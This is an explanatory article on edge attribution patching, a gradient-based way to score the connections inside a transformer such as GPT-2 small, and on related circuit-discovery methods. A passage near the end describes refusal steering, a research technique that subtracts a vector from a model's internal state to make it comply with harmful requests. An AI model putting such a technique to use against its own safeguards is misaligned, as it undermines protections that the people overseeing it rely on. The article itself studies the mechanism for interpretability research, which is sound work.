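# Edge attribution patching: finding the internal connections behind a language model's preference between two outputs

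## Connections inside a transformer and the circuits they form

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much each internal connection of a language model contributes to the model's preference for one output over another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out the computation inside it. A researcher can test a connection directly by changing the signal on it, rerunning the model and recording how the output shifts. Even a small model has tens of thousands of connections, so running this experiment on all of them is slow. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP as a faster replacement. EAP estimates the results for all the connections together from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes inside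 the network.

### Tokens, logits and the example sentence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second, whatever the other logits are.

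The running example is an unfinished sentence from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024): "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) devised the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and named it indirect object identification (IOI), since the missing word is the indirect object of "gave". One procedure that solves it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

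Wang and colleagues studied the task in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 with 117 million parameters. On 100,000 sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name's probability averaged 49%, because the model also gives probability to words other than the two names. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but Hanna and colleagues described it in 2024 as the model that circuit researchers study most often, and many results on edge attribution come from it.

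### The residual stream as a running sum

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries and also encodes the token's position in the text. This embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector the model keeps at each token position. Every later component adds its output to the residual stream.

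The components are attention heads and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons). Attention heads move information between positions. At the last position of the example sentence, a head can collect information from the position of "Mary" and add it to the stream. MLP layers are non-linear networks that process each position separately. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 parallel heads followed by one MLP. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the stream at the final position into logits. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers exchange information through it.

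The arithmetic of the stream determines which components connect to which. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, derive this from the update rule. Write y₀ for the embedding, hᵢ for the stream that layer i reads, and yᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ) for the output that the layer computes, counting attention layers and MLP layers separately. Each layer adds its output to what was there, so hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + yᵢ. Starting from h₁ = y₀, this gives h₂ = y₀ + y₁, then h₃ = y₀ + y₁ + y₂, and in general

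yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁).

Every earlier output is a separate term in the sum, no matter how many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues show that an attention layer's output is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so its term can be split into one term per head.

Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph. A node is a part that reads from or writes to the stream: the embedding, an attention head, an MLP layer or the final output. An edge, written (u, v), carries the output of node u into the input of a later node v. Every node that writes to the stream has an edge to every later node that reads from it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that a program running the model normally keeps only the running total of the nodes' outputs. But the terms are separate in the algebra, so a researcher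 can intervene on one edge by changing u's output in the sum that v receives and leaving it unchanged in the sums that all other nodes receive.

This description omits layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each node by a factor that depends on the whole vector. The node's input is still a sum, but changing one term also slightly changes the scale of the others.

An edge in this graph is only a possible route. The sum contains u's output whether or not v's weights respond to it, and because each head reads from and writes to a small part of the 768-dimensional space, one head may write in directions that barely overlap with those another reads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measured this overlap for every pair of heads from the weights alone. Depending on the model and the type of connection, the overlap in 70–89% of pairs was far from what chance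 alignment would produce. Some pairs were strongly coupled, often across many layers, while others overlapped less than random directions would. This map describes the routes the weights allow on any text, whereas edge attribution is used to find which routes affect the choice between "Mary" and "John" on particular prompts.

Some recent models have several parallel residual streams instead of one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with manifold-constrained hyper-connections, in which learned matrices mix the streams between layers. Each node in such a model reads a weighted blend of the streams, so earlier outputs reach it after repeated mixing rather than as plain terms of a sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind and observe in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly. The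 counts and formulas below apply to single-stream transformers.

### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

An attention head has three separate inputs from the residual stream, which it uses to compute queries, keys and values. It compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to determine how much to attend to each. It then outputs a combination of the values at those positions, weighted by attention. An earlier node can affect any one of the three inputs without affecting the others, so researchers count three edges from each earlier node to each head.

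The layers are numbered 0 to 11, and each contributes 13 nodes (12 heads and an MLP). Including the embedding, 1 + 13ℓ nodes come before layer ℓ. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so no edges connect them. The MLP comes after the heads and receives their outputs as well as those of all earlier nodes.

| Receiving nodes | Earlier nodes, layer ℓ | Inputs per layer | Edges in all |
|---|---|---|---|
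| Attention heads | 1 + 13ℓ | 12 × 3 = 36 | 36 × 870 = 31,320 |
| MLP layers | 13 + 13ℓ | 1 | 1,014 |
| Final output | 157 | 1 (once only) | 157 |
| Total | | | 32,491 |

The figure 870 is the sum of 1 + 13ℓ over the twelve layers. The total number of edges matches the 32,491 that Hanna and colleagues report. Nearly nine in ten of these edges (28,512) connect one head to another.

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. CodeLlama-13B has 40 layers of 40 heads and about ten times as many nodes as GPT-2 small. Counted the same way, it has 3,877,661 edges, which agrees with the 3.88 million that Bhaskar and colleagues cite.

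The count also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model, which Conmy and colleagues treat as a separate step of the analysis. A node could be a single neuron, or a head at one token position. In the graph above, each edge covers a connection at all positions of the prompt. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues instead give each position its own copy of the edges and add edges for the movement of information between positions (*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, 2025). This multiplies the total by more than the number of tokens in the prompt.

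### Circuits, and why edges matter as well as nodes

Researchers expect that a model uses only a small part of this graph for any one task. A circuit is a subset of edges that someone proposes as sufficient to reproduce the model's behaviour on the task. Under the usual condition, given in the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), removing the information that all other edges carry should preserve the output. Hanna and colleagues ask for the smallest subgraph that meets this condition, while Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), require only a sparse one that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They add that the circuit researchers find depends on how they define the graph, select the edges and measure success. For a task about which year can follow another, Conmy and colleagues' search algorithm, ACDC, kept only 68 of the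 roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small.

The best-known circuit is for IOI, and Wang and colleagues worked it out by hand. It contains 26 attention heads in seven groups, and the main computation runs through three of those groups. Duplicate Token Heads, active at the second "John", signal that the name has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for the subject, John) bring that signal to the end of the sentence. There, Name Mover Heads copy whichever earlier name they attend to, and the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads shifts their attention from "John" towards "Mary".

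Wang and colleagues obtained this account by replacing a head's output with its output on a different sentence, but only along chosen paths. These paths could pass through MLP layers, so a path could cover more than one edge. They first replaced the outputs of individual heads only where these fed the Name Movers' queries. The logit difference dropped significantly for four heads in layers 7 and 8, which they called the S-Inhibition Heads. They then traced what these four heads depend on. The value inputs mattered most, while changes that reached the heads through their queries had no significant direct effect. So an edge into an S-Inhibition Head can be central to the task or nearly irrelevant to it, depending on which of the head's three inputs it enters.

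A single score for a whole head hides conflicts between its connections. If a node raises the logit difference by 2 along one route and lowers it by 1.5 along another, its total effect is 0.5, and a ranking of nodes would greatly understate its involvement. Scoring edges also separates a node's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through other nodes, a related distinction that Conmy and colleagues make.

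Keeping a node in a circuit also keeps all its outgoing edges, and there may be hundreds. A head in layer 0 of GPT-2 small has 409. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect of these extra edges in 75 circuits, which they extracted from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a task in which the model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. They evaluated each circuit twice, once with only the selected edges intact and once with every outgoing edge of any node from which a selected edge starts. The looser test inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. This result comes from one task and one search algorithm, but it shows that unselected edges can account for most of the accuracy that a node-level evaluation credits to the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also found that circuits of whole nodes did poorly in *MIB* (2025), their benchmark of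 interpretability methods, and they suggest this is likely because each node adds so many edges to the circuit's size.

### Forward pass, backward pass and gradient

Edges give a finer description than heads and MLP layers, but measuring each edge's effect directly takes a separate experiment. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, compared with a total of 156 heads and MLP layers.

Each such experiment is a forward pass, one run of the model from the input tokens to the logits in which each node computes its output in turn. Altering each edge separately on a single prompt takes 32,491 forward passes, and a reliable result requires many prompts.

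Gradients offer a way around this problem. The method starts with a number determined by the model's output, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The gradient of that number with respect to a vector inside the model is another vector of the same length. Each entry gives the rate at which the logit difference changes as the corresponding internal number changes. A single backward pass computes these rates for the whole model. It starts from the logit difference and works back towards the input, using the chain rule to calculate the rates at each node from the rates at the nodes after it. Training uses the same procedure to get the gradients for adjusting the weights. Edge attribution keeps the weights fixed and needs only the gradients with respect to the nodes' inputs. Syed and colleagues point out that one ordinary backward pass already produces all of these as intermediate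 results.

One pass is enough for so many edges because the residual stream is a sum. A small change to any term changes the sum by the same amount, so all edges that enter the same input share one gradient. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small end at 445 inputs: three for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLP layers, and one for the final output.

A gradient is reliable only for small changes. If one of its entries is 0.2, raising the corresponding number by 0.01 raises the logit difference by about 0.002, but raising it by 10 might not raise the logit difference by 2.

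## Input pairs and the measure of preference

An edge's contribution is the difference in the model's output when that edge carries one signal instead of another. Hanna and colleagues therefore define a task as a set of matched prompt pairs and a metric. In each pair, the clean input x elicits the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input x′ has the same form but is changed to remove or reverse that behaviour. The metric M reduces the model's output to a single number, which is high when the output suits the clean input and low when it suits the corrupted one.

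The basic experiment with such a pair is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on one input and stores its internal values, then runs it on the other input and overwrites a chosen value with the stored one. The stored value comes from the same token position as the value it replaces, so the two inputs must have the same number of tokens.

### Three metrics

Write ℓ(a) for the logit of token a and P(a) for its probability. The three common metrics are

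logit difference: M = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) = ln P(a) − ln P(b)

probability difference: M = Σ P(a) over the tokens a that fit the clean input − Σ P(b) over the tokens b that do not

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence: D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) · ln [P_clean(t) / P(t)], over every token t in the vocabulary.

For IOI, a is "Mary" and b is "John". A head that raises the logits of all names by 2 makes the next word more likely to be a name, but it leaves the logit difference unchanged because it doesn't favour either name over the other. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference largely for this reason. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds that the logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so a node that writes 1 unit in favour of "Mary" adds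 about 1 to M, whatever the other nodes have written.

The logit difference alone doesn't show whether the logit for "Mary" rose or the logit for "John" fell. This matters most in a run on a corrupted prompt, where the model may strongly prefer the wrong name. Any patch that only damages the model will bring the two logits closer together, and M will rise as if the patch had restored the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

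Probabilities are convenient when many tokens are acceptable. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 41. Hanna and colleagues use the total probability of 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41. For subject–verb agreement, with the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", they use the total probability of all plural verbs minus that of all singular verbs.

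The disadvantage of using probabilities is that they respond unevenly to changes in the logits. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which takes its probability from 0.2% to 1.5%, or from 30% to 76%. The same contribution from a node can therefore look negligible or decisive depending on the starting probability. A probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide nodes that lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit includes two such heads. Zhang and Nanda tried to detect them by patching the clean output of each head into a corrupted run and measuring the probability of the right name. That probability was only 0.03 before patching, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03, and their threshold for detection was a drop of 0.027. One of the two heads lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. The same experiment detected both heads when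 it used the logit difference.

KL divergence needs no chosen answers. It is zero when the model's whole output distribution matches the clean run and positive otherwise. A circuit that omits the opposing heads may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. KL divergence can penalise this, whereas a logit difference would count it as a success. But KL divergence is positive whichever way the preference shifts, so it cannot show whether an edge supports or opposes the preference. It also rises when the probabilities of words unrelated to the task change. The basic form of EAP cannot use it because its gradient is zero at the clean input.

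Accuracy changes only when a patch moves one token above another in the model's ranking, so it does not measure partial contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such all-or-nothing measures better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to searching for one.

### How the corrupted input determines what is found

If a node's output is the same on both prompts, swapping one value for the other changes nothing, so every edge that leaves the node has an effect of exactly zero, even if the model needs that node to do the task. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find the parts of the model that distinguish the two people, but it will miss any part that responds only to the fact that the answer is a country, because both prompts require one.

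The position of the change also matters, because attention heads read only from their own position and earlier ones. Two prompts therefore produce identical values at every position before the first token that differs. If a researcher changes only the second "John" in the IOI sentence, the method cannot score anything the model computes at "Mary" or at the first "John".

The table below adapts a list of IOI corruptions from Heimersheim and Nanda to the running example, in which the names appear in the order Mary, John, John.

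| Change | Names in order | Name the model should prefer | What the pair traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" becomes "Sally" | Mary, John, Sally | "Mary" and "John" about equally | Whether a name occurs twice |
| Second "John" becomes "Mary" | Mary, John, Mary | "John" | The right name and its position |
| "Mary" and "John" trade places throughout | John, Mary, Mary | "John" | The right name, but not its position |
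| Three new names | Alice, Bob, Carol | Neither; both are absent | All parts involved in the task |

Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which brings the logit difference M close to zero. M averages 3.56 on ordinary IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, so the gap between the two prompts is about 3.56. Using "Mary" instead produces another ordinary IOI sentence with the opposite answer, so M falls to about −3.56 and the gap doubles. The two pairs also isolate different computations. The "Sally" prompt contains no repeated name, so comparing it with the original exposes the detection of repetition itself. When the replacement is "Mary", both prompts contain a repeated name, and a signal that only indicated a repetition, without identifying the name or its position, would cancel.

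Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption matters, using 500 prompts and scoring whole heads rather than edges. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and used the logit difference as the measure, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, one of the three Name Mover Heads and neither of the two Duplicate Token Heads. When they instead corrupted the first mentions of both names, almost every variant of their method found all three Name Mover Heads. The model and task were the same throughout, so a list of important heads from a single corruption can be seriously incomplete.

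Zhang and Nanda also compared replacing names with adding random noise to the token's embedding, a method from earlier work on factual recall. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave the right name 58% of their attention on average, but with noise they split their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the values of the S-Inhibition Heads fully recovered the logit difference after a name replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda concluded that noise can disrupt the mechanism under study as well as remove information, and they recommend replacing tokens with similar ones.

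In the agreement task, the corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet", changes the number of the subject but keeps "cabinet" singular. A head that reads only "cabinet" and pushes towards "is" therefore gets no score, even though it affects how hard the sentence is. To find that head, a researcher would have to change "cabinet" to "cabinets" and keep the subject the same.

For Greater-Than, Hanna and colleagues change the starting year from 1741 to 1701, so that nearly every two-digit ending becomes valid. Comparing the two inputs reveals the parts of the model that use "41" as a lower limit, while the effects of parts that only make the model produce a two-digit number cancel out. A corrupted year of 1740 would have been a poor choice because it makes only one more ending valid, 41 itself.

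### The direction of patching

A researcher can put corrupted values into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, or clean values into a corrupted run, which they call denoising. Noising tests whether the clean value is needed to maintain the model's behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is enough to restore that behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give completely different results, as two small hypothetical circuits show. Suppose node C works only if both A and B send it the right signal. Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour because B's signal is still corrupted, and the same holds for B. Now suppose that either signal is enough. Noising A alone has no effect because B still works, whereas denoising A restores the behaviour.

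The second arrangement occurs in real models. When researchers disable a Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small, other heads partly compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the original head's effect, leaving 30% visible.

In their other example, which concerns connections, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that combines the two words. Three edges matter: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. In a corrupted run, restoring the edges from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to recover "Prize", because the head then computes the right output by itself. In a clean run, all three edges must stay clean to preserve the answer. Denoising can therefore succeed by restoring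 only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising every edge outside the circuit tests the whole circuit.

Edge attribution usually estimates the effect of noising. The exact effect of an edge is the change in M when that edge alone carries its corrupted value in a clean run, so a negative effect means the edge supports the preference. Edges that can substitute for one another will have small effects by this definition, even with no estimation error. Zhang and Nanda used denoising in their experiments and left the comparison with noising to future work. Their results show that the choice of corruption matters, but not how much it changes edge scores.

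### Corrupted, mean and zero values

Ablating an edge means removing the information it carries by putting another value in its place. For an edge from node u to node v, the researcher can replace u's output in the sum that v receives with u's output on the corrupted prompt, its average output over a dataset, or zero. These replacements remove different amounts of information.

Replacing a node's output with its value on the corrupted prompt removes only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing it with an average removes whatever distinguishes this prompt from the rest of the dataset, which may include its topic or length as well as its names. Replacing it with zero also removes any constant part of the output, which later nodes receive on every prompt. Zero is not a neutral value for a node whose output is never near zero, and Hanna and colleagues note that zero ablation can break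 a model even when the node is unimportant to the task. They regard averages as a reasonable alternative to corrupted values. Other researchers learn the replacement value by optimisation. Benchmark scores vary with the kind of ablation.

Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer corrupted prompts because the researcher can change a chosen property and hold the others fixed. They recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and broad ones for confirming a circuit. Giving everything outside the circuit values from a prompt with three new names is a harder test than using a prompt with only one name changed.

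### Preferences with no right answer

M does not require one of the outputs to be correct. In Hanna and colleagues' gender-bias task, the model reads "The nurse said that" and M is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man". Neither pronoun is an error, but M still measures the model's preference between them, and the corrupted prompt reverses that preference.

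Choosing a metric is harder when the behaviour is a tendency without two obvious output tokens to compare. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied anchoring, the influence of an irrelevant number on a numerical estimate. Their 100 questions have correct answers, but the behaviour of interest is movement towards the irrelevant number, which can happen without changing the model's final answer.

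One study of anchoring turned each question into a multiple-choice item with nine options, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before the question, a sentence about a slot machine mentioned one of the anchors. The control prompt replaced that number with a string of X's of the same token length. The metric was the logit of the correct option's letter minus the logit of the anchor's letter. The control prompt was the clean input, and the anchored prompt was the corrupted one.

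Before scoring any edges, they checked this metric against behaviour in four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They computed each model's expected answer from its probabilities for the nine options. In all four models, low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it, by 2% to 20% of the range of options. The metric fell in all eight combinations of model and anchor, by 0.12 to 7.10 on average. For high anchors, the rank correlation between an item's fall in the metric and the size of its shift in expected answer was 0.73 and 0.75 in the two base models, but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned Llama. The metric is thus a good stand-in for anchoring in some of these models, but a weak one for high anchors in the instruction-tuned Llama.

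The number of options also affected anchoring. The instruction-tuned Qwen model showed the expected shifts in both directions on 66% of items with nine options but only 2% with two, so a contrast built on two options would have had almost no anchoring to explain.

Owusu and colleagues then ranked edges with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients taken at several points between the two inputs. They scored circuits by how much of the gap between control and anchored prompts the top-ranked edges preserved, averaged over circuit sizes, with a maximum of 1. Edge circuits scored 0.915 to 0.971, while circuits of whole nodes from the equivalent method scored 0.602 to 0.714. Circuits for low and high anchors shared about two-thirds of their edges at 5% of the graph, and each worked nearly as well for the other anchor. Transfer between base and instruction-tuned models was less reliable.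 In the base Qwen model with low anchors, the model's own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of the gap, but the tuned version's top 5% recovered only 29%. All these circuits were found for one logit difference in a multiple-choice format, and Owusu and colleagues expect that other metrics could highlight different parts of the computation.

### A contrast between two internal states

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used the same prompt for the clean and corrupted runs. They studied refusal steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to make a model refuse a harmless request, or subtracts it to make the model comply with a harmful one. The runs with and without steering differ only from the layer where the vector is applied, so Cheng and colleagues used the steered hidden states as the clean input and the unsteered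 ones as the corrupted input.

A refusal has no single answer token either. The researchers fed the model a complete response and computed M separately at each position, as the logit of the token the steered model ranked highest minus the logit of the token the unsteered model ranked highest. They skipped positions where the two models agreed and averaged the edge scores over the rest. The two compared tokens change from position to position, and the researcher does not have to choose them in advance.

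Steering affects the whole distribution, so they also defined a directional form of KL divergence,

M = D(P_unsteered ‖ P) − D(P_steered ‖ P),

where P is the output of the patched run. It rises as the output moves away from the unsteered distribution and towards the steered one. Plain divergence from the unsteered output would also give a high score to an edge that moved the output away from both.

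When edges were scored using EAP-IG and the logit difference, about 10% of the edges from the steering layer onwards in Gemma 2 2B, 11% in Llama 3.2 3B and 8% in Qwen 3 8B were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect. Almost all of the highest-scoring edges led to the values of attention heads, the MLP layers or the final output, and almost none led to the heads' queries or keys. This suggests that steering changes the information heads pass on and has little effect on where they attend.

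Cheng and colleagues tested this on generated text, without using the edge scores. They steered the model while keeping every attention pattern as it was without steering, which reduced steering's effectiveness by 8.83% on average. Doing the same with the value vectors reduced it by 64%. This is stronger support than a faithful circuit alone, because the test measured whether the model refused, rather than the metric used to find the edges. The result covers only refusal, with one steering layer in each model.

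### Doing without the corrupted prompt

All these studies depend on pairs of prompts that someone designed to contrast. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, object that the pairs are laborious to make and that the resulting circuit reflects their peculiarities. The two prompts in a pair must match in length and tokenisation and differ only in the relevant feature, which is manageable for template sentences but much harder for natural text or behaviour that unfolds over several steps. They also cite findings that circuits from one fixed template do not always carry over to paraphrases.

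Some of this dependence is legitimate. A researcher who replaces "John" with "Sally" is asking a different question about the model than one who replaces it with "Mary", and they should get different answers. The objection is stronger when two researchers mean to ask the same question but get different circuits because of incidental wording.

Zhang and colleagues' alternative, Spectral Circuit Analysis, uses paraphrases in place of corrupted inputs. For each of 100 examples of a task, they take five paraphrases and compute the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights, then average over the paraphrases. Effects of wording should tend to cancel in the average, while the gradient's response to the task should remain. They next group the weights by layer and type, with attention and MLP weights in separate blocks. In each block, a singular value decomposition finds the main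 directions that the 100 averaged gradients share, and the method keeps enough of them to cover 95% of the gradients' squared size. The score of a unit u in block B is

I(u) = consistency(B) × share(u).

Consistency is close to 1 when the gradients of different examples point the same way in that block and close to 0 when they cancel. Share is the unit's portion of the retained directions, adjusted for its number of weights.

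On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small, Spectral Circuit Analysis produced rankings of heads that were mostly comparable to those from EAP and EAP-IG. It did better within the first ten heads on four tasks, including gender bias and naming the country of a capital. On three others, it needed roughly 20 to 40 heads to reach a level that EAP-IG reached with 5 to 15. For IOI, the top ten heads from both Spectral Circuit Analysis and EAP-IG all belonged to Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit. Over the full ranking, Spectral Circuit Analysis had an average precision of 0.694, compared with 0.86–0.89 for the EAP family, mainly because it did worse on the heads that detect repetition. In Pythia-160M, its results were comparable to the EAP family's on only six of the twelve tasks.

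A method that doesn't subtract a corrupted run can also give credit to parts of the model that do the same work on every prompt. Zhang and colleagues found nine heads in the first three layers of GPT-2 small that ranked highly across tasks, and the directions associated with these heads supported the right answer on all twelve tasks. The corresponding set in Pythia-160M showed no clear effect.

Spectral Circuit Analysis removes only part of the hand-made contrast. Its loss still compares chosen outputs, such as "Mary" and "John", and Zhang and colleagues still used corrupted inputs to evaluate the rankings. The paraphrases also need to be designed. A language model drafted the templates, and the researchers checked them against a list of rules. The method also ranks 144 heads and 24 MLP weight matrices rather than edges. It can indicate that an S-Inhibition Head matters for IOI, but not whether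 the signal from the second "John" enters through that head's queries, keys or values.

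## The exact effect of one edge and its first-order estimate

Applying activation patching to one edge at a time can separate the signals that enter a head's queries, keys and values. In GPT-2 small, head 6 of layer 8 is an S-Inhibition Head and head 9 of layer 9 is a Name Mover Head. The edge from the S-Inhibition Head into the Name Mover's queries should carry the signal that shifts attention from "John" towards "Mary". To measure how much the model's preference depends on this edge, a researcher replaces the S-Inhibition Head's output with its value from the corrupted sentence only where it enters the Name Mover's queries.

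### Patching a single edge

Write u for the node that sends the signal, v for the input that receives it, and hᵥ for the sum that v reads on the clean input x. Node u's output is zᵤ on x and z′ᵤ on the corrupted input x′. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the model on x′ and store z′ᵤ.
2. Run the model on x, store zᵤ and record the metric M(x).
3. Run the model on x again, but give v the input hᵥ − zᵤ + z′ᵤ in place of hᵥ.
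4. Compute v and all later nodes as usual from there, and record the new value of M.

The exact effect is the change in M:

Δ(u, v) = M(x, with hᵥ − zᵤ + z′ᵤ as the input to v) − M(x).

*Observable Propagation* (2023) writes the step 3 patch in the same form. If the patch lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 3.0, the edge's exact effect is −0.5, and the edge supports "Mary" over "John". Syed and colleagues define the effect as the absolute value of this change, so their measure doesn't show which name the edge supports.

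Nothing in the run changes before v. The Name Mover then attends differently and writes a different vector, which affects every later node that reads it. The exact effect therefore includes all routes from v to the logits. It excludes every route from u that bypasses v, because the other nodes still receive zᵤ.

Patching the whole node u instead overwrites its output, so all later nodes receive the corrupted value. This is equivalent to patching every edge that leaves u at once (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024), which for head 6 of layer 8 means 113 edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, warn that changing so many routes may have unintended side effects. The effect of patching the node also does not generally equal the sum of the 113 edges' exact effects, because some edges may compensate for each other and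 others may have an effect only in combination.

An edge patch lets the change take any route after v. Researchers can be more specific with a path patch, which confines the change to chosen routes. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) does this by giving each reader of a node its own copy of that node, so that one copy can change while the others stay clean. The result corresponds to the path-specific effect in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Miller and colleagues consider path patching often intractable for testing circuits because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

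When Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the IOI circuit by hand, they froze every head except the sender at its clean output but let the MLPs recompute, so a patch's effect could pass through MLP layers. The exact effect of an edge excludes these routes.

Researchers still compute exact effects for whole graphs when the model is small enough. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) did so for all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, with 200 examples per circuit, but not for larger models with roughly a million edges. It used the exact effects to check a pattern found with gradient-based scores. A circuit found on IOI prompts had failed on a sequence-completion task, and vice versa, while a circuit found on an equal mixture of the two kinds of prompts had worked to some extent on both tasks. Exact effects gave the same ordering by faithfulness, the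 share of the model's metric that a circuit preserves. The mixed circuit scored 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion, while each single-task circuit scored between −0.15 and 0.14 on the other task.

### ACDC: testing edges one after another

The effects of individual edges are not enough to determine which edges to keep together. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, selects the edges during the experiments. It automates what researchers had done by hand, which was to start at the output, find the important incoming edges and trace them back to earlier nodes.

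The user supplies a graph of the model, pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge of the full graph G.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the final output back to the embedding.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Give the edge its corrupted value, keep the corrupted values on all edges already removed, and run the model.
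4. Compare the output with that of the full model, using KL divergence averaged over the prompts. Remove the edge permanently if

D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ,

and otherwise restore it.

When the algorithm has visited every node, H is the circuit. A larger τ makes removal easier and gives a smaller circuit.

The quantity in step 4 differs from the exact effect even when both use the same metric. The exact effect is measured by changing one edge in an otherwise clean run, while ACDC changes the edge in a run where thousands of others may already carry corrupted values. This helps when two edges can substitute for each other, because once ACDC removes one, the other becomes essential and ACDC keeps it.

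One disadvantage is that the result can depend on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues tested later senders before earlier ones and report one case in which the order affected their results. The threshold also limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. A thousand removals that each raise it by slightly less than τ can together raise it by almost 1,000τ.

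ACDC has trouble finding parts of the model that work against the right answer. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of KL divergence, the IOI runs missed the Negative Name Mover Heads, the two heads that lower the right name's logit. Corrupting an edge from such a head increases the logit difference, so ACDC always removes the edge. With KL divergence, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

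The replacement values also affect the result. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly at any positive threshold when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with corrupted activations.

### Deriving the estimate

Measuring the exact effect of each edge takes a separate forward pass. In the 2023 post *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed treating a patch as a small change and estimating its effect from the gradient. Nanda also extended this idea from nodes to edges, and Syed and colleagues built EAP on it.

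The derivation begins by treating M as a function of one edge. Let g(e) be the value of M when the edge (u, v) carries the vector e and the run is otherwise clean. Then g(zᵤ) is the ordinary clean value M(x), and the exact effect is

Δ(u, v) = g(z′ᵤ) − g(zᵤ).

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its value and derivatives there. Keeping only the first derivative gives

g(z′ᵤ) ≈ g(zᵤ) + (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇g(zᵤ).

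Subtracting g(zᵤ) from both sides leaves an estimate of the exact effect:

Δ(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇g(zᵤ).

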